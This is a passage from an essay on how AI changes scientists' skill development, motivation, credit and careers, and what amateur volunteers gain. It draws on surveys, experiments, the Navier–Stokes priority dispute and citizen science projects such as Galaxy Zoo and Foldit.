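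The quality of the work people do with AI doesn't show how much they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that when people had asked AI for help with logic puzzles, their scores with it overstated how well they would do without it. Fan proposes testing people without AI before and after a long period of use, including on unfamiliar problems, and randomly varying whether AI gives them answers, hints or comments on their own attempts.

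For researchers, such a test might give doctoral students an hour without AI to find the false step in a plausible proof. If AI is shifting skill from routine to higher-level work, as calculators did, students trained with it might be slower at routine derivations than earlier students were, but better at finding the false step. If they are worse at both, AI is not affecting skill the way calculators did.

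## What scientists enjoy, and what AI does to motivation

Young researchers will stay in research only if they want to do it, however well AI trains them. Philosophers who defend the search for its own sake also assume that people enjoy searching. Psychologists and sociologists have tested some of this, but mostly before machines could do research, or on people who aren't researchers.

### What scientists say they enjoy

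In 2021 the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan and his colleagues surveyed nearly 3,500 physicists and biologists in India, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Vaidyanathan explains in Theos' *Beauty is truth* that they were interested in beauty, but presented the survey as a study of work and well-being so that they wouldn't hear only from scientists who cared about beauty.

Ritz and Vaidyanathan report in *Aha = wow* that 75% of the scientists saw beauty in the things they studied, such as cells or stars, and nearly 95% had at some point found it beautiful to understand something. Only about 31% felt clarity at least a few times a month at seeing how things fit together. One British physicist told the interviewers that the real practice of science was "ugly or hideous", with a lot of drudgery and swearing.

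Scientists who had more of these experiences also had higher well-being. The researchers scored well-being out of 70, counting health, relationships and whether life felt worthwhile, among other things. After allowing for age, rank and country, they predicted a score of about 44 for someone who never experienced beauty, awe or wonder at work, and about 56 for someone who had weekly experiences of all twelve kinds they asked about. The gap shrank to about eight points once they also allowed for burnout, distress and other troubles.

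Few scientists are at either extreme, though. The plain correlation was only 0.19, so the frequency of these experiences accounted for less than 4% of the differences in well-being. Happy people may also be quicker to notice beauty.

If scientists enjoy understanding most, they could go on enjoying it after machines make the discoveries. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that what he likes most is "going from not understanding something to understanding it". But Ritz and Vaidyanathan, following the philosopher John Dewey, think understanding is more satisfying after a struggle. The scientists answered the survey before ChatGPT existed, so their answers can't show whether they would find the same beauty in something a machine had worked out and explained to them.

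Questions about beauty also can't show how much scientists care about other things, such as independence. In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen studied more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge, independence or money tended to produce more innovations, while those who cared more about job security tended to produce fewer.

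Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that each of a group of young biologists had received, and found that firms which let their staff take part in science and publish offered lower salaries. The biologists who took these jobs may have accepted lower pay for the pleasure of research, for the reputation that publishing brings, or for both.

People also want their work to be useful. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner tested this in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013) by hiring about 2,500 people online to mark cells in medical images. They told some that they were helping cancer researchers, told others nothing, and told a third group that their work would be thrown away. People who thought they were helping were more likely to take the job and did more of it. Those who expected their work to be thrown away did as much as those told nothing, but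 did it less carefully.

A mathematician who proves a theorem a year after a model did is in much the same position as that third group. But the people marking cells were doing a dull job for little pay, and someone who loves number theory may care much less whether anyone needs the result.

### Experiments on motivation after using AI

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence against the common hope that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the interesting work. The study asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from occupations they knew well, and used patents to estimate which tasks AI was most likely to affect. Workers associated those tasks more strongly with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less affected tasks with relationships and meeting people in person.

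The workers weren't researchers, and the patents indicate which tasks AI could do or speed up, not which tasks people have lost. A programmer who enjoys writing code may enjoy it more with an AI assistant.

Suqing Wu and colleagues ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people to test how using AI affects motivation afterwards (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). The tasks were ordinary office work, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review, according to Fortune (2025). Some people did one task with ChatGPT and then a different task without it, while others did both without it.

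The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, a summary for managers, reports that AI improved people's work. Performance reviews were longer and more analytical, and emails were warmer. But when people then did a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (interest in doing something for its own sake) fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. People who did both tasks without AI felt much the same on each.

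The researchers think AI removes the most demanding part of a task, which is often the part that makes it engaging. People also felt less in control while using AI. Their sense of control came back when they worked alone again, but their enjoyment didn't. They may have been bored only because the new task seemed laborious after working with AI. If so, the boredom might wear off within an hour.

This result may not carry over to research, because few people would choose to write a stranger's performance review, whereas scientists mostly choose their problems and may work on them for years. The figures also measure changes in how people rated their feelings, so an 11% fall doesn't mean they worked 11% less. Still, scientists often alternate between tasks with AI and tasks without it during the day. If the result does carry over, AI could make the work they keep for themselves feel duller, even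 if they kept it because they liked it.

Later studies used other tasks, so they don't directly confirm or refute the result. In *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026), 162 people composed music with AI tools that did a little, some or most of the work. The more the tools did, the less effort people felt they were making, and the less they felt the music was theirs. This sense of ownership fell more among expert musicians than among novices.

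*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* suggests a similar effect on writers. Those who played only a passive part in the early creative work could be less satisfied and write worse, and the best writers may have been affected most. Researchers are experts too, so experiments on the general public could understate how much they would mind a passive role.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Too much, too little, or just right?* found in its experiments that people's sense of well-being was highest when they shared the work with AI, and lower when they or the AI did most of it. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews which found that AI may increase university students' motivation, perhaps because immediate help makes them feel capable.

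These results are consistent if what matters is which part of the work people give up. A biologist who thinks up her own experiment and has a model write the plotting code keeps the part that the writers missed doing, while one who tests a model's list of hypotheses gives it up.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a paper that seemed to settle how AI affects real scientists' motivation. It described a large company whose materials scientists discovered more after they were given an AI tool, but were less satisfied with their work. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the paper, according to Futurism. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and that the European Central Bank and the research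 service of the US Congress both cited it.

On 16 May 2025, in *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussions. MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that Toner-Rodgers had left, but privacy law prevents it from disclosing the outcome of its review. According to an editor's note from The Atlantic, the website that hosted the paper later removed it, citing concerns about the data and incomplete ethics approval.

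If nobody can vouch for where the paper's data came from, its figures aren't evidence about any scientists, and quoting them with a warning doesn't fix that. A warning would make sense if the figures were merely imprecise, because a rough measurement is still evidence about whatever was measured. Averaging these figures with sound results would only make the average less reliable, and if a later study found similar ones, the match would be a coincidence and wouldn't confirm them. MIT's statement doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, that AI makes scientists happier.

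The paper may have spread so easily because many people already suspected that AI would take over the creative work and leave scientists with the chores. The congressional report and the central bank's text date from March and April 2025, after MIT had begun its review in February. Because the review was confidential, readers who learned of the finding from either one would have had no reason to doubt it.

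More trustworthy studies of scientists working with AI are much smaller. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) surveyed 13 climate scientists who had written a report with an AI assistant. All of them estimated that the assistant had made them at least twice as fast. The survey also covered quality and trust, but not whether they had enjoyed the work.

### Which tasks researchers want to keep

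Researchers have also said which parts of their work they would rather not hand over to AI. In 2025, a Nature survey asked 3,785 doctoral students in 107 countries how comfortable they were with using AI for five tasks. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) sorted the students into four groups according to their patterns of answers.

| Share of students | Finding and summarising papers | Writing, data and experiments |
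|---|---|---|
| 44% | Fairly comfortable | Much less comfortable |
| 34% | Mildly uncomfortable | More uncomfortable |
| 16% | Very comfortable | Comfortable |
| 7% | Mostly "don't know" | Mostly "don't know" |

The students chose to take part, so they may not be typical. The survey also asked about comfort rather than enjoyment. A student may dislike AI writing a paper because it feels like cheating, even if they find writing miserable.

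Established researchers make a similar distinction. According to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, a survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier found that 58% used AI, most often to find recent papers, but that they preferred to do creative work themselves. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* describes interviews with 17 scientists. Many would gladly hand over coding, large datasets and paperwork to spend more time on fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. One young biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills to teach future students.

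People disagree most about using AI for reading. Most of the doctoral students in the largest group were happy for AI to summarise papers. But the researchers studied in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) used AI to scan many papers and insisted on doing the careful reading themselves. Perhaps both groups want AI to find the right paper but differ over when a summary is enough.

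Researchers may hand over to AI the tasks they say they want to keep. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* reports that they tend to use AI most for the tasks that take up most of their time, and that testing ideas is a common use. They may also feel they have little choice. In a 2026 Nature poll of 1,907 scientists, reported by BizPac Review (2026), 48% felt negative about AI and 30% positive, but almost 60% thought they would fall behind without it. If scientists who hand over the enjoyable tasks publish more, others may have to do the same, even if they would all have preferred to keep those tasks.

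### Personal accounts

In 2026 Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student in pure mathematics, wrote a widely shared post about having a "spiritual crisis". According to Olson's column in the Taipei Times, Hampshire feared that AI was taking away the most meaningful part of the work and turning mathematicians into spectators.

The mathematician who wrote *Mathematicians need to act* learned from a friend's text message that an OpenAI model had settled a famous problem about infinite groups. The writer felt shock, then anger, and said the news "ruined my morning". The writer studies percolation, the way random connections join into large clusters, and had never worked on the problem. The distress therefore seems to have come from wondering what purpose mathematicians still had, rather than from being beaten to a solution.

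The same essay quotes another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, who points out that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem-solving and might not want to continue without it. This is consistent with the survey of physicists and biologists, since a person can find beauty in understanding something but find it dull to be told the answer.

Christina Pagel's reaction was more mixed, because much of what distresses her also excites her. She called her own post an existential crisis, but she also expects the Riemann proof to contain a "treasure trove" of new links between branches of mathematics, and is frustrated that nobody yet knows where they are.

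Some scientists say that AI has improved their lives. *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI* (Rincon, 2026) describes conversations with several older physicists, mathematicians and astronomers who were glad to be free of coding, writing papers and preparing proposals. François Rincon, an astrophysicist, thinks they are badly wrong, and reports that several younger colleagues feel sick about AI's spread through their departments. Since he disagrees with the satisfied users, he had no reason to invent them, but he is also unlikely to describe their satisfaction fairly. The older scientists also have secure jobs and already know how to do the work they are giving up.

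Wouter Mol, a scientist who works with AI agents, keeps some of the struggle by having the model ask him questions instead of giving him answers when he wants to understand something. *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* (Mol, 2026) gives the example of an equation for how particles collide and merge. To count the new particles of size 8, the equation adds up the collisions between every pair of sizes that make 8, then halves the total. When Mol asks why the total is halved, the model asks him to guess. It is halved because the sum includes both 3 hitting 5 and 5 hitting 3, which are the same collision. The explanation takes only a sentence, but anyone who works it out alone gets a small version of the pleasure that Ritz and Vaidyanathan describe.

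Personal accounts like these are good evidence that some people have such feelings, but a poor guide to how many do. People with strong feelings are more likely to write about them, and readers are more likely to share a post about a spiritual crisis than one by someone who feels fine.

Many of the accounts are also predictions, and people often overestimate how long a setback will make them unhappy. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young academics how they would feel in the years after being refused a permanent post. They expected that refusal would leave them much less happy than people who got one, but academics who had been refused were about as happy as those who had succeeded. This is some comfort to mathematicians who despair about AI, but their case may differ because an academic who loses a job can still believe in the subject.

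### Whether people value work less when a machine made it

Scientists might find their work more rewarding if other people valued it because a person had done it. Experiments suggest that audiences for art care whether a person made it. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed viewers AI-generated images but told them that people had made some of them. Viewers rated those images higher than the rest, especially for profundity and worth.

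Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found something similar with poems in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Readers who didn't know who had written the poems preferred the machine's poems to those by famous poets, but readers gave a poem lower ratings when they believed a machine had written it, whoever had really written it.

This may be partly because people admire effort. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger and colleagues found that people thought more highly of a painting if they believed it had taken 26 hours rather than four.

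None of these experiments concerned scientific discoveries. Bao, Wu and colleagues came closest in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). They took unsolved puzzles from scientists' own recent papers, had language models suggest hypotheses, and asked the scientists to rate them. More than 5,000 people in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences gave usable answers. The most cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses just as highly as others did for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true.

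Prejudice against machines could explain this, but it could also be that successful scientists have more ideas of their own than they have time to pursue. Scientists in general preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they found them less novel. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to tell some scientists that the same hypotheses came from a colleague.

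Mathematicians could run a cleaner experiment on the sum-product conjecture, because both people and a model have disproved it. Readers could rate the human and machine proofs for depth and interest, with the authors' names swapped for half of the readers. Everyone would know that the proofs were correct, so differences in trust would matter less than they do with hypotheses. If readers rated a proof as less deep when it was credited to a machine, they would be judging the author as well as the mathematics. That would give some support to mathematicians who hope that people will always prefer human proofs, but only for readers who can follow the proofs.

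## Credit and careers when discoveries are cheap

Mathematicians get jobs mostly for proving something first, so even if readers turn out to prefer human proofs, that preference would rarely help a mathematician get hired.

### Why scientists race

Scientists have long quarrelled over who made a discovery first. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Robert Merton doubted that vanity explained these quarrels, because modest people took part, and so did friends and colleagues with nothing to gain. He argued that scientists are expected to do original work, and that they learn from recognition that they have done it. An inventor can patent a machine and charge people to use it, but a scientist who publishes a law of nature keeps little but the credit. Universities and funding agencies use that credit to decide who gets jobs and money.

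The priority rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, which is harsh on someone who comes second by a week. The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so rewarding only the first discoverer roughly matches people's rewards to what they contributed.

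In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher pointed out that competition for credit can also help by spreading researchers over several approaches. Suppose ten people want to solve a problem. One approach has a 60% chance of working and another, independently, has a 30% chance, provided at least one person tries it. If all ten choose the better approach, they have a 60% chance of solving the problem, and each has a 6% chance of the credit. The first to switch has the other approach to herself. If a coin toss decides who finishes first when both approaches work, her chance of the credit is 21%. Others will follow her until three people are on the second approach and seven on the first, when nobody gains by moving. Although each person was only trying to improve their own chance of the credit, the chance that someone solves the problem has risen to 72%.

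A company can get the same spread of approaches by giving orders, without offering credit for taking an unpromising route. OpenAI told some groups of AI agents to prove the Navier–Stokes conjecture and others to disprove it, encouraged them to try different methods, and passed the most useful insights between groups. If machines do most of the solving, the race for priority will be less useful to science, though people will still need jobs.

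### A race against a machine

Suppose a person solves a problem at a constant rate of h per year and a machine at a constant rate of a. The chance that the problem is still open after t years is e^(−(h+a)t). The chance that the person then solves it in the next brief interval is that number times h times the interval's length. Adding this up over all intervals gives the person's chance of coming first, which is h/(h+a).

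If a person's discovery rate h is 0.05 per year, they would need 20 years on average working alone. They have a 50% chance of coming first against an equally fast machine, and about a 2.4% chance against a machine with a rate of 2 per year, which needs six months on average.

The formula assumes both sides have unlimited time, so it overstates how much an equal rival reduces a person's chances. In a three-year doctorate, the same person has a 14% chance of solving the problem with no rival and a 13% chance of solving it first against an equal one. Against the fast machine, the chance is still only 2.4%.

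The formula also covers only a single problem, and machines are much better at some problems than others. If the machine's rate is 2 on half the problems and zero on the rest, its average rate is 1, and putting that average into the formula gives the person a 4.8% chance of coming first. But a person with unlimited time who picks a problem at random will come first 51% of the time. Someone who can tell which problems the machine can't solve will do better still, though that advantage may shrink when the company releases a new model.

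Finally, the formula assumes that the two rates are constant and independent. In reality, people use the machines too, and a company may start working on a problem because it hears that somebody is about to solve it.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Under the official rules of the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that a flow can break down may include an outside force on the fluid, as long as the force is smooth. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct breakdowns in a 2021 dissertation, and he and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, later extended it. Quanta Magazine explains that they combine infinitely many layers, each of which behaves well by itself. The combined flow breaks down, but the combined force isn't smooth. The two AI teams then found ways to make it smooth.

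The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction and are usually easier to handle, so the teams worked on both.

| Equations | Outside force | Who announced a breakdown | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Not smooth | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | By 2023 |
| Euler | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 7 September 2026 |
| Euler | None | OpenAI | 8 September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | 8 September 2026 |
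| Navier–Stokes | None | Buckmaster and Alpöge | November 2026 |

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a computer-checked proof of their Euler result by 22 August, with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. They delayed releasing it to write a readable version, but rushed to publish when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI made its own announcement 12 hours later.

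OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It set its new model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems, and moved most of its agents to Navier–Stokes after they solved the unforced Euler problem. When it had a checked proof, it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, who it believed had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority. It says neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the approaches appear to be different".

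Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain that he and Alpöge were working together privately, not on behalf of their employers. He says that in the calls that followed, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI suggested that Buckmaster write up the company's Navier–Stokes proof without Alpöge, because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck has called the accusations against him false and inflammatory.

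They also disagree about data. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster doesn't claim that the model trained on them, but says he couldn't get an answer when he asked. OpenAI says it can't rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but that this is unlikely. An anonymous Belgian researcher, who knows Buckmaster slightly, replies in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that a conversation without its author's name can still contain an original strategy or a list of lemmas.

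According to the researcher, using the confidential drafts would have been a serious breach of trust, putting thousands of agents on a strategy after hearing it was promising would have been unfair, and finding a similar method independently would have been legitimate. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened. But by OpenAI's own account, a rumour about other people's progress prompted it to start. Its agents started on Navier–Stokes no earlier than 1 September and solved it in about 88 hours, a pace of roughly 100 such problems a year.

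OpenAI's paper lists "OPENAI" as its only author. The Belgian researcher objects that this hides who chose the problem, directed the agents and selected their results. The listing also leaves readers to work out whose ideas came first. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Baker complained that much of the news coverage hadn't mentioned them.

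There is also some doubt about what OpenAI should get credit for. Scientific American reported that the problem as written was solved, but that many experts think of the problem as having no outside force. *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge removed the force in November and again posted an unpolished paper, this time before releasing the formal proof. Buckmaster said they couldn't risk waiting "after last time".

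Scientists could once claim a discovery before they finished their work. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have released their formal Euler proof in August and written the explanation afterwards, but a rival with thousands of agents could then have started from it. In both cases, readers got a worse paper because the researchers feared coming second. Mills also asks whether researchers can safely use a company's tools for unpublished work when the company may compete with them.

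### When a theorem stops being evidence of understanding

Hiring committees may learn less from a theorem than they used to, even when no one disputes who proved it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis argues that mathematicians create value mainly by inventing concepts, but that their profession rewards them for proving theorems. He calls this their "honor code". The arrangement was reasonable because concepts are hard to judge, proofs are easy to check, and people could rarely solve a famous problem without inventing a concept. A solution was therefore evidence that its author had invented one.

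David Bessis, who left academic research to found a machine-learning company, made his name by solving a classical conjecture about the symmetries called complex reflection groups. The key was a definition from an earlier paper that he never submitted to a journal, though he says the definition took most of the creative effort. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definition. This did him little harm because he had done both. AI can produce the solution without the definition, or at least without anyone who understands it.

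Suppose that 20 out of 100 applicants for a post understand their field deeply. Before AI, 10 of those 20 had proved a notable theorem, and so had 2 of the other 80, perhaps with a lot of help from a supervisor. An applicant with such a theorem therefore had a 10 in 12 chance, or 83%, of being one of the 20. If AI lets 19 of the 20 and 64 of the 80 produce one, that chance drops to 19 in 83, or 23%, barely above the 20% chance for an applicant picked at random.

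Bessis also thinks rewarding the first proof discourages the work that should come after it. Before his last invited conference talk, he added a new theorem to the final slide, hoping some young mathematician would write it up. He later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone's reason to write it up. He says Math Inc did the same on a larger scale when it overtook the volunteers on the sphere-packing project. The volunteers could still build a usable library, but the company had already taken the credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proof, advised young people to choose "less shiny projects" that companies were less likely to destroy.

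A mathematics professor who commented on the essay said that colleagues, including some very good ones, don't seem to follow any such code, and that researchers at elite universities may have more to fear than people who always saw teaching as part of their work. This correction is fair, because Bessis's account applies more to jobs that depend on solving famous problems than to the many that depend on teaching a good course.

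But Bessis was right about how quickly the problem would arrive. Before any of the year's famous results, he imagined that within a year an AI company would announce a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He didn't expect exactly that, and the real proof was more than eight times as long. He also warned that mathematicians would look like sore losers if they waited until such an announcement to explain that theorems had never been the point. William Thurston had made that point in 1994, but hiring committees kept counting theorems.

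Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, says editors seem to be agreeing that journals should judge the mathematics in a paper, however much of it came from AI. That makes sense for readers, who want to know whether a paper is worth reading. But hiring, tenure and prize committees have used publication in a good journal as evidence that the author is a good mathematician. If journals stop considering who did the work, those committees will have to find out for themselves. Baker expects teaching and exposition to count for more and thinks talent for research won't be enough by itself.

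### What the Harvard summit recommended

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians stop giving most of the credit to whoever first proves a result, particularly when AI tools can supply the proof with little work. The summit brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry at Harvard on 22 and 23 October.

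It recommends credit for independent proofs and partial progress even when AI has produced something similar. This would help a doctoral student whose problem a model solved in the third year of their degree. Other contributions would include turning a checked AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics, asking new questions, maintaining shared libraries of formal proofs and leading a community.

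A smaller recommendation that could matter just as much is that papers using a result should cite whatever source most helps the reader, even if it isn't the first proof. If a model produces a proof and a person writes the version that everybody reads, the person would then get the citations.

The report recommends that hiring and promotion still depend mainly on deep expertise, but that committees accept more kinds of evidence of it, such as explanatory videos or a statement about how the applicant communicates mathematics. It also suggests that departments might let applicants leave future plans out of their research statements. It gives no reason for this, but a five-year plan may be obsolete before the interview, and an applicant may not want to circulate good ideas that somebody could give to a model.

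Larger groups of authors could list who did what, as laboratory scientists do. Where the roles aren't clear, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it, even if a computer has checked it. A paper by "OPENAI" would have to name people to meet that standard.

Participants at the summit admit that this may mean more work for existing staff for a while. Another practical problem is that a committee that wants to reward an independent proof has to know that the applicant didn't get it from a model.

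### Whether exposition is any harder to automate

Exposition has one advantage over theorems as a basis for careers. Strevens's defence of the priority rule depends on a second discovery adding little, but a second explanation can add a lot. Thurston found that topologists and analysts needed different explanations of the same proof. Someone who explains the Riemann proof to physicists in 2028 could do something useful even if someone else explained it to number theorists in 2027. So a slower writer doesn't lose everything to a faster one, and committees would have less reason to reward only the first writer.

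An exposition, though, is weak evidence of ability for the same reason a theorem is. A model can write one, and a committee can't tell from the text how much the applicant understands. A guide to the Riemann proof appeared within days of the proof. Statements about communication are probably the easiest part of a job application to have a model write. Contributions to formal libraries have the same problem, since agents already write millions of lines of Lean, although most of it is hard to reuse. If departments count expositions as they counted theorems, applicants will soon submit more of them than anyone can read.

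Committees could get better evidence by interviewing applicants. Someone who has only a model's explanation of a proof will struggle when an expert asks what happens if they drop one of its assumptions. But if three examiners interviewed 200 applicants for an hour each, they would spend 600 hours between them, or 15 working weeks. They would have to interview only a shortlist, still chosen from the applicants' papers, expositions and letters. Letters may therefore become more important, because a supervisor has watched a student think for years. That would favour students with famous supervisors, which is an old complaint about letters. Theorems used to help with this problem, because a student nobody had heard of could get a job by proving something remarkable.

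A better test would help departments decide whom to hire, but they would also need money to hire them. If readers can get a good explanation from a model for a few dollars, a department will find it hard to justify a salary for writing one. Teaching is in a stronger position for now, because universities already pay for it and a committee can ask an applicant to teach a class and see how they handle students' questions.

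## What amateurs contribute and gain

Amateurs who hunt for comets or work on number theory in their spare time earn nothing from their discoveries, which science could usually manage without. If they carry on once a machine can do the same work, they must get something from research besides pay and the knowledge that they are needed.

Much of science was amateur until the nineteenth century. Pierre de Fermat was a lawyer, William Herschel was working as a musician in Bath when he discovered Uranus in 1781, and Charles Darwin lived on family money and never held a paid scientific post. These examples show that people will do research without pay, but not that they will do it when nobody needs the result, since nobody else had found Uranus when Herschel did.

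### Sorting galaxies

A galaxy's shape holds clues to its history, such as whether it has merged with another. In 2007 astronomers had pictures of nearly a million galaxies and too little time to look at them, so they launched Galaxy Zoo, a website where anyone could sort the pictures by shape. Volunteers classified nearly all of them. The project grew into Zooniverse, a platform for similar work in many sciences. Zooniverse had almost 3 million registered volunteers by 2025, according to *Crowdsourcing Star-Formation Research and the Power of Participatory Science* (2025).

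The volunteers' answers were also well suited to training a machine. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) describes a neural network that learned from them and then classified 313,789 galaxies. Its predictions of volunteers' answers were about as accurate as asking 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question. Where the volunteers largely agreed, it matched their answers about 99% of the time. The astronomers asked for 40 opinions on each galaxy that would improve the network most, and five on each of the others.

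Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) report in *Galaxy Zoo* on a later round called Cosmic Dawn. At least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images without machine help. The astronomers then trained their model, Zoobot, on those answers and used it to help with the other 30,676, so people saw more of the difficult and interesting ones. Tens of thousands of people took part over six months. The project found 51 new gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light from other galaxies behind them.

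People are still better than the model at rare or complicated shapes, and at noticing things nobody asked them to look for. Volunteers spotted the "Green Peas", a class of small galaxies that form stars very quickly. A Dutch schoolteacher, Hanny van Arkel, noticed a strange glowing cloud of gas that astronomers now call Hanny's Voorwerp, Dutch for "Hanny's object".

But people can't classify galaxies as fast as telescopes observe them. *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) cites an estimate that one upcoming survey will observe 20 billion galaxies. Volunteers made almost four million classifications during Cosmic Dawn. At that pace, they would need about 2,500 years to classify all 20 billion galaxies once.

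Galaxy Zoo still has volunteers despite automation, but it is hard to tell whether interest has fallen. It had 174,764 registered volunteers in November 2008, but that figure includes everyone who had ever signed up. *Gravity Spy* (2023), about a project in which volunteers and a classifier sort noise in gravitational-wave detectors, notes that most people take part in citizen science rarely, and often only once.

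### Folding proteins

Foldit players lost more of their original task. Scientists at the University of Washington launched this online game in 2008. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and their score rises as its shape becomes more stable. In *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (2010), Seth Cooper and colleagues reported that players had beaten the laboratory's own software on five of ten test puzzles and roughly matched it on three. A year later, after more than a decade of failed attempts, scientists worked out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus using a model that players had produced in about three weeks.

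AlphaFold 2 made most puzzles of that kind unnecessary in 2020. By then many players had moved on to designing new proteins, which means choosing a chain that will fold into a shape not found in nature. Brian Koepnick and colleagues tested 146 of the players' designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded into stable proteins (*De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, 2019). Foldit's developers later added AlphaFold to the game so players could check whether a design was likely to fold as intended.

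Protein design didn't remain a human speciality for long either. In 2023 protein designers at the same university published RFdiffusion, an AI system that generates new proteins. There seems to be no published count of Foldit's players before and after AlphaFold, so Foldit shows that a project can find new work for its volunteers, but not how many wanted it.

### What volunteers say they want

In their paper *Galaxy Zoo*, Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013) analysed 10,992 responses to a survey of the project's volunteers from 2008 and 2009. Respondents chose their most important reason for taking part from a list of twelve drawn from earlier interviews.

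| Most important reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Contributing to original research | 39.8% |
| Interest in astronomy | 12.4% |
| Seeing galaxies few people have seen | 10.4% |
| Beauty of the images | 8.9% |
| Fun of classifying | 2.8% |
| Learning | 1.6% |
| Meeting people | 0.2% |

The largest group of amateurs wanted to contribute, and a machine that classifies galaxies as well as they do could take that away. Only one in 36 chose fun, which no machine can take over. This makes it harder to argue from the example of amateurs that being needed doesn't matter.

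The survey doesn't settle the question, though. Only about 6% of the people who received the newsletter invitation replied, and they were probably the keenest. Some may also have chosen contributing to research because it sounds respectable. When respondents rated each reason out of seven instead of choosing a main one, they gave contributing an average of 5.9, about the same as beauty and a little below their general interest in science. Those who had chosen beauty or fun as their main reason rated contributing lower, at about 5.2, so some volunteers would probably mind a machine doing the research much less than others would.

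Automation may even make it easier for amateurs to see galaxies that few people have seen. If a telescope photographs 20 billion galaxies and software sorts them, no person will look at most of the pictures, so anyone who opens one at random could be the first human to see that galaxy.

Nobody seems to have tested how volunteers react when they learn that a machine shares the work. The obvious way is to tell a random half of them and compare how many in each half come back. *Citizen Science and Machine Learning for Research and Nature Conservation* (2024) recommends telling volunteers that their labels train automated systems, because people work harder when they can see the larger purpose. That may be true while the system is being trained, but the message is less encouraging once the volunteers' labels are no longer needed.

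Leaving people only the hard cases could also discourage them. In *This Image Intentionally Left Blank* (2015), Alex Bowyer and colleagues found that volunteers on a project to identify African animals in photographs stayed longer when more of the pictures had no animal in them. Software that removes the empty pictures saves volunteers time, but it may also lead them to stop sooner.

### A conjecture solved on a Monday afternoon

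Galaxy Zoo's volunteers do a task that professionals designed for them. In 2026 a few amateurs used AI to do what professionals had failed to do. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* is about Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics. One Monday afternoon in April he gave ChatGPT a problem from Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, without knowing its history.

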